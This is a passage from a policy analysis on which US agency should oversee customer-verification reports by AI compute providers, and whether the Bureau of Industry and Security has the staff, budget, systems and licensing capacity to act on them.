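Small accounts are different because the possible fine far exceeds the profit. The 2024 proposal allowed a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If a customer brings in $2,000 of profit and the provider risks $250,000, the provider does better to refuse once the chance that the customer is barred passes about 3 percent. A $3,000 review to find out would cost more than the profit. A cheap certificate with legal protection could decide whether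 providers serve such customers at all. The argument for a safe harbor is therefore strong under any rule that covers small accounts, though the November rule covers only large ones.

Large customers could still be refused if the provider feared losing its chips as well as being fined, since BIS can cut off a foreign operator's supply. If the provider in Johor stood to lose a business worth $200 million as well as the $22 million, it would refuse anyone more than about 4 percent likely to be barred. In the earlier example of 500 large customers, about 6 percent of the 52 without a clear ownership record were barred, so a provider applying that limit would turn away all 52, including 49 lawful ones. Protection from fines alone would barely change this. BIS would have to promise that a provider that followed the listed steps would not lose its chips over one bad customer.

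## Which US agency should be in charge?

Some government body has to write the terms of a safe harbor, receive providers' reports and punish providers that break the rules. BIS does most of this for AI chips now, largely because export law was the tool available. But in November 2026, other parts of the government wrote BIS's main rule on renting compute, days after the Treasury secretary publicly criticized the Commerce Department for inaction.

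The best agency would have legal authority over providers, access to intelligence, a system for receiving confidential reports, technical knowledge of AI, the power to punish violations, and no conflicting missions. Congress can grant the authority and the power to punish in one act. An agency can build a reporting system fairly quickly, as the DEA did within about a year once Congress required a central database of suspicious drug orders. Technical expertise takes longer to build, because the government competes with AI companies for the same people. A conflicting mission is the hardest to fix, because it usually comes from the department the agency belongs to.

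| Candidate | Authority over providers | Intelligence | Confidential reports | AI knowledge | Power to punish | Conflicting missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, export controls | Mainly chips abroad | Good | License files | Chips more than models | Strong | Department promotes exports |
| BIS, technology supply chains | Foreign customers, if it finishes a rule | Good | None for customers | Some | Strong | Same department |
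| FinCEN | None | Good on money | Large and long established | Little | Fines | Treasury negotiates trade with China |
| CISA | Little | Good on hackers | Cyberattacks | Some | Weak | Needs companies' goodwill |
| CAISI | None | Some | Test results, by agreement | Best | None | Needs companies' goodwill |
| FBI and intelligence agencies | Case by case | Best | Classified systems | Some | Arrests, by the FBI | May prefer to watch a suspect |
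| New office | Up to Congress | By agreement | To build | To hire | Up to Congress | Probably fewest |

### BIS and its export controls

Most published designs put the Commerce Department in charge. Egan and Heim proposed putting a new unit there, and Heim and colleagues a central authority. The House also chose Commerce when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control the rental of computing power.

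BIS already sets the chip thresholds, keeps the Entity List and reviews license applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments, which contribute their own intelligence. Its agents can make arrests, and willful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. A provider in Johor that needs a license for its next shipment of chips has much more reason to cooperate with BIS than with any other US agency.

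The main objection to putting BIS in charge, apart from its small staff, is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American companies sell things. Most of the department would welcome a shipment of 100,000 chips that BIS might consider dangerous.

Oracle's deal with Tencent, a large Chinese technology group, may be an example. According to a New York Times report summarized in Rogelberg's *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026), administration officials approached Oracle about canceling a $7 billion contract to lease chips to Tencent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected because canceling the contract would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Better identity checks would not have settled the matter, because everyone involved knew who the customer was and the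 officials disagreed about what to do.

### The rule that BIS issued but did not write

BIS described the November rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Agencies often revise rules at the White House's request, but they rarely announce that another body wrote one. BIS gave no reason, and no official seems to have explained it since.

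Work on the rule began before the Megaspeed scandal broke. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August that a small group in the administration was working on it. The scandal probably affected the timing, since Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

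By then the two departments were quarreling in public. Axios reported on November 11 that Lutnick had been the main bottleneck for a major policy on Nvidia chips and China, a claim the administration disputed, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026). Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen". He said he was frustrated because President Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100, as Catalini and Rugaber reported in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). BIS released the rule that weekend.

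The Treasury and the White House may have taken over the drafting because Commerce was too slow, or Commerce may have wanted China, and perhaps Nvidia, to know whose idea the rule was. These are guesses, and both could be true.

The Treasury could write the rule but not issue it, because the Export Control Reform Act gives that power to the Commerce Secretary. CyberScoop reports that Commerce relied on that act to skip the usual notice and comment. The Treasury also has no stated part in adding countries to the list of five, one of the main decisions the rule leaves open. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Secretary can add them after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

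On paper, Commerce shares control of the Entity List with other agencies. A majority of an interagency committee can add a company, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal through two higher bodies to the president. But Commerce chairs the committee and both higher bodies, and the Treasury votes only in some cases. If the Treasury had a vote on Megaspeed, the three departments that Bessent said agreed on the company would have had three of the five votes. Nobody seems to have said publicly whether the committee voted on Megaspeed.

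### A bad secretary or a bad place for the job?

In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials described "chaos", "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of smuggling. If the problem is one secretary, Congress would be unwise to redesign an agency around him, since he may have left by the time a new law takes effect. Curi's *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction* (2026) reported that the president was standing by Lutnick on November 12. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'Nobody likes Lutnik'*, some analysts now see his coming testimony to Congress as a test of whether he keeps his job.

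Trump offered a different explanation on November 16, the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that he suggested Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump added that he understood both sides. If he was right, Commerce was acting on a concern the president shared, and any other department might have done the same.

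The same concern applies to the Treasury. Bessent has led trade talks with China, and a week after criticizing Commerce he said that no further limits on selling older Nvidia chips to China were needed, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). This is consistent with his earlier objection to selling chips above the H100. But the Treasury's support for tighter controls in one dispute doesn't mean it will always want them.

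### The technology supply chain office

Another part of BIS, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, drafted the 2024 proposal for identity checks. The Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) sets out how the office reviews deals in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. In June 2024 the office banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software.

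The best argument for this office is that Commerce gave it the 2024 proposal. Under the emergency powers behind that proposal, the office could require checks on a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, which Commerce's export control officials can't easily do under current law.

However, the office usually deals with foreign technology used in the United States, whereas customer checks concern American technology that foreigners use. When BIS announced the December 2024 rule, it quoted the office's director, Elizabeth Cannon, on policing foreign adversaries' technology "in the United States". The office has also left the identity proposal unfinished for almost three years, under two presidents. Choosing it would do nothing about the conflict with trade promotion, because it answers to the same secretary as the export side.

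### FinCEN

Advocates of customer checks by cloud providers often cite banking as the model. The article in Issues in Science and Technology, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites it to show that reporting customers to "federal authorities" is normal, but doesn't say which agency should get the reports. Egan and Heim also borrowed from banking but chose Commerce. FinCEN seems to have few advocates for this job, though it has some advantages.

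FinCEN has decades of experience keeping reports secret, and unlawfully disclosing a suspicious activity report is a crime. It can already see the payments behind an order. It also belongs to a network of more than 170 national financial intelligence units, including those of Singapore and the British Virgin Islands. If the company ordering 1,000 chips in Johor were suspected of laundering money, FinCEN could ask both units about it through this existing network.

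However, FinCEN has no authority over compute providers. The Treasury can extend the Bank Secrecy Act to businesses that resemble or replace financial institutions, but companies that rent out chips do neither, so Congress would have to pass a law. FinCEN's staff also know little about training runs, and they would be collecting a new kind of report when police follow up few of the existing ones.

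### CISA and CAISI

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would fit the original purpose of customer verification, which was to catch foreign hackers on rented servers. It knows how attackers use those servers and warns companies about them every week. A 2022 law directs it to collect reports of major cyberattacks from operators of critical infrastructure within 72 hours.

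CISA mostly advises. Companies share information with it partly because it has little power to penalize them, and they might share less if it began fining cloud providers. It also lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Export controls and training runs are far from its expertise, so it could reasonably receive reports of suspected hacking but would be poorly suited to running the whole scheme.

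The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the opposite strengths. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Lutnick made it the industry's main government contact for such testing when he renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It could judge better than anyone at BIS whether 1,000 H200s for six months is enough computing power to matter.

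CAISI, which is part of NIST, has no power to issue orders or impose penalties. NIST's reputation depends on companies trusting it as a neutral technical body, and it would find that trust hard to keep if it became a regulator that set penalties. CAISI would be more useful advising another agency on thresholds.

### The FBI and the intelligence agencies

After Russian hackers got into US agencies through SolarWinds software, Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers could set up on American networks and leave before investigators could get a warrant. His agency is not allowed to freely monitor networks inside the United States, so it lost sight of them there. This is the best argument for sending customer information straight to investigators, because the FBI could act on a name the same day.

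Investigators build cases, though, and providers need quick answers about many customers who have done nothing wrong. Intelligence agencies may also prefer to let a suspect keep renting so they can watch what the suspect does. Foreign customers would probably object most to this choice. A bank in Jakarta might accept an export agency holding its ownership records but rent elsewhere if the NSA held them.

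### A new office and the bills in Congress

In 2023 Microsoft proposed a new US agency to license the most capable AI models and the data centers that run them, with customer checks as one condition of a license. A new agency could employ experts on both AI models and front companies, and it would have no duty to promote exports. Microsoft would be among the first companies it licensed, and critics argue that large companies favor licensing because smaller rivals find licenses harder to get.

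The idea of taking export controls away from the Commerce Department long predates the debate over AI. In the early 1980s Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, proposed moving them to an independent Office of Strategic Trade because he thought a department that promoted trade couldn't police it, but Congress left them at Commerce.

A new office could open quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, by taking over staff and powers from other regulators. An office overseeing compute providers could start the same way with staff from BIS and CAISI, but its head would probably still answer to a president who was negotiating with China.

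By contrast, the three major congressional proposals on frontier AI as of December 4 would each put their regulator in the Commerce Department, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The proposals mainly place duties on companies that develop models, and none appears to require compute providers to check their customers.

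A regulator that approves models can review only the developers it knows about, and reports of large rentals would be one of the few ways to find a developer that never came forward. In April 2024 four senators, led by Mitt Romney, proposed a framework under which companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would vet their customers and report the largest users to the same body that oversaw models. The senators left open whether that body should be part of the Commerce or Energy Department, a committee of agencies or a new agency. The bill that Romney and others introduced that December gave the role to an office in Commerce.

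### One agency to receive reports, another to punish

No candidate meets all six criteria, so dividing the job is attractive. In banking, FinCEN writes the reporting rules and receives the reports, while agencies that already supervise banks send examiners to see whether the checks work. In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, capped the size of its US retail business. FinCEN could not have imposed the cap, which may well have hurt the bank more than the fine did.

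The split has also failed badly. Senate investigators found in 2012 that the OCC had known for years about weak money-laundering checks at HSBC's American bank but had treated them as a consumer compliance matter. The OCC took formal action in 2010, when the bank had a backlog of about 17,000 unreviewed alerts. FinCEN received HSBC's reports but had no examiners in the bank to tell it what was missing from them, so it depended on the OCC, whose main job was something else. Until the agencies signed an agreement in 2004, examiners did not have to tell FinCEN about most of the violations they found.

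Compute has no equivalent of the bank supervisors who already make yearly visits, so splitting the job between two agencies would save nothing. Congress would have to create the second agency's inspectors. The volume of reports doesn't require a split either, because a few hundred large customers would produce only a handful. A separate agency to receive reports makes more sense for small accounts, which would produce thousands.

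Another reason to split the duties between agencies is that a compute provider that discovers it has served a barred customer might report its mistake sooner to an agency that couldn't fine it. Pilots, for example, have sent confidential reports of their own safety mistakes to NASA since 1976 because they didn't trust the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licenses. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. That method wouldn't work for reports about customers, which have to identify the customer.

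CISA writes the security standard for some sensitive data deals, and the Justice Department enforces it. The department's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits some data deals with countries such as China and restricts others. A company may go ahead with a restricted deal if it meets security requirements that CISA (2025) wrote after joining the department's meetings with industry. Similarly, CAISI could define which compute rentals are large enough to matter, and BIS could punish providers that ignored the definition. This looks like the most useful split for compute, because each agency would do what it already does well.

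Having one agency receive the reports and another enforce the rules would probably not have helped with Megaspeed. If Bessent's account is right, several departments knew enough to want action, but the one with the legal power to act didn't. Sending the reports to the Treasury would have left it no better informed and still without that power. A deadline would address the problem more directly. If another agency asked BIS to act on a customer and BIS had not decided within, say, 30 days, the request could go automatically to the president, as a disputed license application can after 90 days. Given what Trump said about China, he might also have chosen to wait, so Congress could require a confidential notice to its banking and foreign affairs committees whenever BIS missed the deadline.

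## Can the Bureau of Industry and Security act on what providers report?

BIS holds most of the legal powers over AI chips, so providers' reports would probably go there. Its present staff could handle reports about the few hundred customers that rent enough computing power to reach the November threshold, but not reports about every doubtful small account. BIS would struggle with those even with the much larger budget it has requested. Staffing is only part of the problem, because BIS has reportedly taken no action against some companies that other officials flagged.

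### From a report to a penalty

Suppose the provider in Johor reports that it has rented 1,000 chips to the Singapore company whose owner nobody can name. An analyst at BIS would first look for other reports about the company, its director or its address, then check license files, watch lists, banks' reports to FinCEN and whatever the intelligence agencies will share. If the company still looked suspicious, an agent would open a case, and BIS could ask Singapore for the owner's name or send an officer to the data center.

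BIS could then warn the provider, tell it by letter that serving the customer requires a license, propose adding the customer to the Entity List, fine whoever broke the rules, or refer the case to prosecutors. If the provider applied for a license, a separate group of officials would review the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments.

Most of these enforcement tools date from a time when BIS controlled only goods. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, BIS issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Two-thirds of those actions stopped goods in transit. Stopping shipments doesn't work against a customer who rents chips that reached Malaysia a year ago, so BIS would have to rely more on letters, listings and fines.

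### Money and people

| | Earlier | Latest | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $190 million (fiscal 2024) | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 (fiscal 2026) | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | – | 25 (fiscal 2026) | 65 |
| On-site checks | 1,509 (2023) | 1,840 (fiscal 2025) | – |
| License applications processed | 37,943 (2023) | About 30,500 (2025) | – |
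| Average wait for a license | 38 days (fiscal 2023) | 62 days (2025) | – |

The 2026 budget figure comes from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). That budget was well short of the $303 million BIS requested in the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The staffing figures for 2026 and 2027 come from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that enforcement was "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. This admission deserves some weight because Kessler was also defending his record, though agency heads who want money often say similar things.

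BIS as a whole wants 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Subtracting the increases Kessler described from that total leaves at most about 670 positions now, up from 585 in 2024.

Nobody outside the department seems to know how many of those positions are vacant. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counted 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, or 9 percent. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports "significant personnel turnover" at BIS since then. The loss of about 20 percent of staff that critics often cite is for the whole Commerce Department, which also includes the Census Bureau and the weather service. BIS said in its annual report that it was rapidly adding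 enforcement staff in 2026.

Stories about cuts to the BIS budget are also out of date. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* dates from April 2025, when the White House withheld $20 million of emergency money, 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget. The administration now wants to nearly double that budget, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* describes as the largest increase in the bureau's history.

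Congress seems willing to provide most of the $450 million. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), contains the full amount. The committee approved it 32 to 28 in May, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million. But the Senate text was still a committee draft on November 12, and the stopgap law that funds the government runs out on December 11.

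Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers expect another stopgap to hold funding at existing levels until February or March. If it runs to March 31, BIS will spend half the fiscal year at its old rate, with about $108 million less than half of what it requested. Congress could add an exception for BIS, but the White House requests listed by Trapnell are for defense, missile defense and wildfires. The House bill would at least let BIS keep $180 million until it is spent, so the bureau would not have to rush to spend a late increase by September.

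### Records in four places

An analyst would have to search several unconnected systems to check the Singapore company against everything the government knows. GAO found that BIS processes license applications in an unclassified system, while the Defense, State and Energy departments review them in a classified one that the Pentagon runs. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a classified website, which only a few officials at the other departments can open. It sends more material by classified email before meetings.

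As a result, reviewers can miss what BIS already knows. Energy officials told GAO they were not always aware that a background report on a company existed, so they didn't know to look for it. Some reviewers recommended refusing an application just to start the formal dispute process, because BIS then had to share its information with everyone.

A provider's report would arrive on an unclassified computer system, while the intelligence that might identify the customer's owner is on a classified one, so someone has to transfer the name between them. That is manageable for a dozen reports a month but would take up much of the 10 hours per report assumed below. BIS acknowledged the problem and asked in its 2025 budget for $3.5 million, less than 2 percent of its spending, to begin modernizing. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to give reviewers access to all relevant information. Kessler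 did not mention computer systems in his prepared testimony on the 2027 budget.

GAO also found that BIS had removed license conditions after the other departments had agreed to them. The Pentagon identified seven such licenses. BIS said it had restored the conditions on two. It said the conditions it dropped from the other five either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. This matters for compute because a license for a data center would probably work mainly through its conditions, such as a cap on how many chips a Chinese customer may use.

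### Visits abroad

BIS carried out 1,840 on-site checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 22 percent more than GAO's figure for 2023. The 25 officers stationed at US embassies did about 88 percent of them, roughly 65 each. The checks usually took place after the goods had arrived. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a license, about one for every 565 applications.

An officer who visits a factory can see whether a machine is where the buyer said it would be. At a data center, an officer can count the chips, but finding out who is using them requires contracts, billing records and login addresses, and someone who can interpret them. The foreign government also has to allow the inspection. At sixty-five visits a year, each officer has less than four working days per visit, including travel and paperwork.

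BIS has had trouble staffing even the simpler checks. Another audit, GAO's *Export Controls*, found that staffing gaps, limited training and possibly conflicting duties hampered the Commerce Department's monitoring of exported firearms, and that the department lacked sufficient data on whether checks happened on time.

### Waiting for a license

A license application has a legal timetable. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the other departments have 30 days to give their views after BIS refers the application to them, and that period is paused only in a few cases, such as when the applicant has yet to answer a question.

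BIS calls its 62-day average expeditious because the law allows 90 days. It also says that the average was already 60 days in 2024 and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. If those figures are right, most of the slowdown since 2023 happened before the current administration took office.

Companies that sell chips report much longer waits. Semiconductor Industry Association members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). In the US-China Business Council's August 2026 survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some companies had applications pending for one to two years. Only 30 percent thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures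 and timelines, compared with 47 percent for other export control agencies. Both groups represent exporters who want faster licenses, and CSIS warns that its own survey, which also found waits far above the official average, leans toward chip companies. But the official average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so it leaves out those still pending.

Understaffing may be one reason for the delays. GAO found that the part of BIS that handles licenses had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose by about half between 2013 and 2023. The same unit now also runs the tariff investigations that the administration has greatly expanded. But BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, so workload alone can't explain longer waits. Senator Elizabeth Warren cites reports from Politico and the trade press that Kessler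 may be holding up applications to review the documents himself. If so, hiring more licensing officers would mostly increase the number of applications waiting for his review.

The November rule requires data centers that already served large Chinese customers to have a license by February 17, 2027. If licensing takes as long as the 2025 average, an operator that applies after December 17 will get its answer after that deadline, and a government shutdown on December 11 would delay it further.

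### The case that enforcement has grown stronger

BIS collected about $324 million in administrative and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Indictments rose from 112 to 162. Kessler argues that companies can no longer treat penalties as a cost of doing business. The administration also says its predecessor approved more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, while BIS approved only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

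A few large settlements account for most of the growth in fines. BIS's own civil penalties came to $108 million in 2025, and Cadence paid $95 million of that. The remaining $13 million is close to the $10 million total for 2024. Kessler said in July that civil penalties in 2026 had already reached twice the 2025 level, but February's $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials alone exceeds that. Bosch also settled, for $36 million. Big fines may still deter other big companies, and CSIS notes that pending legislation could raise them further.

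The rise in indictments depends less on single cases, but the indictments cover far more than technology. BIS lists 65 convictions in fiscal 2025. None of the first ten involves AI chips; they include cases of guns and drones sent to Mexico, false paperwork for stolen vehicles, aircraft sold to smugglers, and toxins shipped to China.

The enforcement record on AI chips is shorter but includes serious cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and director of Super Micro. BIS helped lead that investigation and calls it the largest chip smuggling case ever.

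All of these cases concern shipped hardware. BIS has no comparable record on rented computing power, which it mostly did not regulate until November. Its cases also take a long time. Cadence's illegal sales ran from 2015 to 2021, and the company settled in 2025. A fine four years after the sales end may deter a company that expects to still be in business, but it would come far too late to interrupt a six-month training run.

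### Senator Warren's questions

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent BIS two letters in July 2026. In the first, on July 23, she asked about a side effect of dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, using a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that entitles her to information held under the export rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration*).

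BIS wrote its January 2025 rule for contract chipmakers, or foundries, after Huawei used a shell company to order what Warren says may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC. The rule presumes that advanced chips are restricted, but that presumption worked only while the AI Diffusion Rule required a license for them worldwide. Warren argues that when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it reopened the route Huawei had used.

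In her second letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on July 29, she asked how many employees had left BIS since January 2025, why licenses took 62 days, and why updates to the Entity List had nearly stopped. According to the letter, BIS had added no entities to the list since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. She also cited a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

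Warren set a deadline of August 12. It isn't clear whether Commerce answered either letter. The November rule tightened part of the foundry rule, and Commerce listed Megaspeed and its associates that month. Those actions may be the closest thing to an answer that Warren receives.

A staff shortage doesn't easily explain the pause in listings, because BIS added far more names in 2023 with a smaller enforcement unit than it has now. If Reuters is right, officials had already done the work on those 100 companies, and someone senior decided to wait. A provider's report about a Chinese group would then face the same delay, however quickly an analyst read it.

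### How many reports could BIS read?

If an analyst takes 10 hours to read a report, search the systems and write up the result, and works about 1,750 hours a year after leave, holidays and training, then 1,000 reports a year would require about 6 full-time analysts. Handling 20,000 reports a year would require about 114.

Suppose that one report in 20 leads to a 400-hour investigation and a visit to the data center.

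| Work | 1,000 reports a year | 20,000 reports a year | What BIS has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and matching | 6 people | 114 people | 299 enforcement positions of all kinds |
| Investigating one in 20 | 11 people | 229 people | The same 299 |
| Visiting those data centers | 1 officer abroad | 15 officers abroad | 25 officials abroad |

To handle 1,000 reports, BIS would need about 17 analysts and investigators, or 6 percent of its enforcement unit. BIS could manage this, but it would be a strain because the unit already has more leads than it can follow. To handle 20,000, it would need about 343, more than the whole unit has, and agents would have to drop every case about guns, aircraft parts and Russia.

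The number of reports depends on who the rule covers. In the earlier example of 500 large customers, honest providers would together send only 14 reports of suspicious activity a year, about a month's work for one analyst. In the other example, a single provider with 50,000 customers of all sizes sent 545 reports. Fewer than 40 providers like that would send 20,000.

The 10 hours per report is a guess, and the answer is proportional to it. An experienced analyst might dismiss an obvious false alarm in one hour, but a report about a customer with owners in three countries could take a week. Front companies will be overrepresented among the reports that matter.

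### More money and more experts

The budget request would help most with investigations. If BIS filled all 669 enforcement positions, 1,000 reports would take 17 people, under 3 percent of the unit, but 20,000 would still take 343, about half. BIS has asked for only 57 new people to generate leads and prosecute cases, half the number it would need just to read 20,000 reports.

Hiring 370 people into a unit of 299 would take years. New agents need security clearances and training, and experienced agents have to supervise them in the meantime. BIS might also be hiring the wrong mix of staff. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. It had last made one in 2016, and its budget requests stopped mentioning that plan after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked how BIS chose the number of positions it requested each year, BIS supplied no analysis. Commerce agreed to produce a plan, and Congress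 could reasonably ask to see it before funding 1,077 positions.

In June 2026, Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act. According to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026), the bill aims to increase the bureau's funding and would create technical advisory committees on subjects such as chips, AI and robotics. Committee members would sign nondisclosure agreements and rotate every three years. The bureau would also have 120 days to report to Congress on a 2025 rule against smuggling AI chips.

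Outside experts could help BIS decide what a 1,000-chip cluster can do, or when to raise the threshold. But they could hardly read reports about individual customers, because many would work for those customers' competitors. The bill would therefore improve the rules more than the handling of reports.

### Automated sorting

Software could do much of the first reading. It could group reports that share a director, address or payment account, add up one customer's chips across providers, and list the most worrying combinations first. Current AI models could also draft the summaries for analysts. If these tools cut the reading time from 10 hours per report to 2, BIS would need 23 people instead of 114 to read 20,000 reports.

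Even with software sorting the reports, BIS would still need the 229 investigators, so the total would fall only from 343 to about 252. Sorting also requires the data to be in one place, so BIS would first have to fix the split between its classified and unclassified systems. Providers would need to use the same identifiers for customers. Analysts should also read a random sample of the reports that the software ranked low, to find out what it was missing.

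### Fines and fees

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 2025 figures support him, since the $324 million in penalties is well above the $179 million increase he wants for enforcement. But that income depends on catching a company like Cadence or Applied Materials every year. A unit that had to fund itself through fines would also look for companies with money. The Singapore shell company has no money, and BIS would have trouble collecting from a small operator in Johor.

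Fees would be a steadier source of funding. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for officials' time, spending 10 hours reading a report costs $1,500. If 500 large customers each produced a report every quarter, the reading would cost $3 million a year, or $6,000 per customer. That is 0.04 percent of what a customer at the November threshold spends on chips. The Patent and Trademark Office, also part of Commerce, already covers its whole $5.2 billion budget from fees.

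Congress would have to change the law before BIS could charge providers a fee. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for handling license applications. The House spending bill lets the bureau keep payments it collects for "materials or services", but that is a narrow basis for a compulsory charge on foreign data centers. Providers would also pass the fee on to customers. A flat fee of $1,500 would make small accounts unprofitable, so it suits only a rule limited to large customers.

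### Fewer reports

Narrowing the reporting duty costs nothing and reduces BIS's workload the most. If every provider reported every customer above the November threshold four times a year, BIS would receive about 2,000 reports, which 11 people could read.

With a high reporting threshold, BIS would miss small accounts and orders split to stay below it. A lower threshold of, say, 250 chips would catch more of the split orders, but nobody knows how many customers rent that many. BIS could start with the higher threshold and lower it after seeing how long the reports take to review.

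Another office would have to handle small accounts. The technology supply chain office, which drafted the 2024 proposal, got about 100 positions in 2023. Kessler told the House that the office is now heavily focused on keeping Chinese and Russian technology out of cars. He said he expects its work to stay steady and that the president's budget requests no increase for it.
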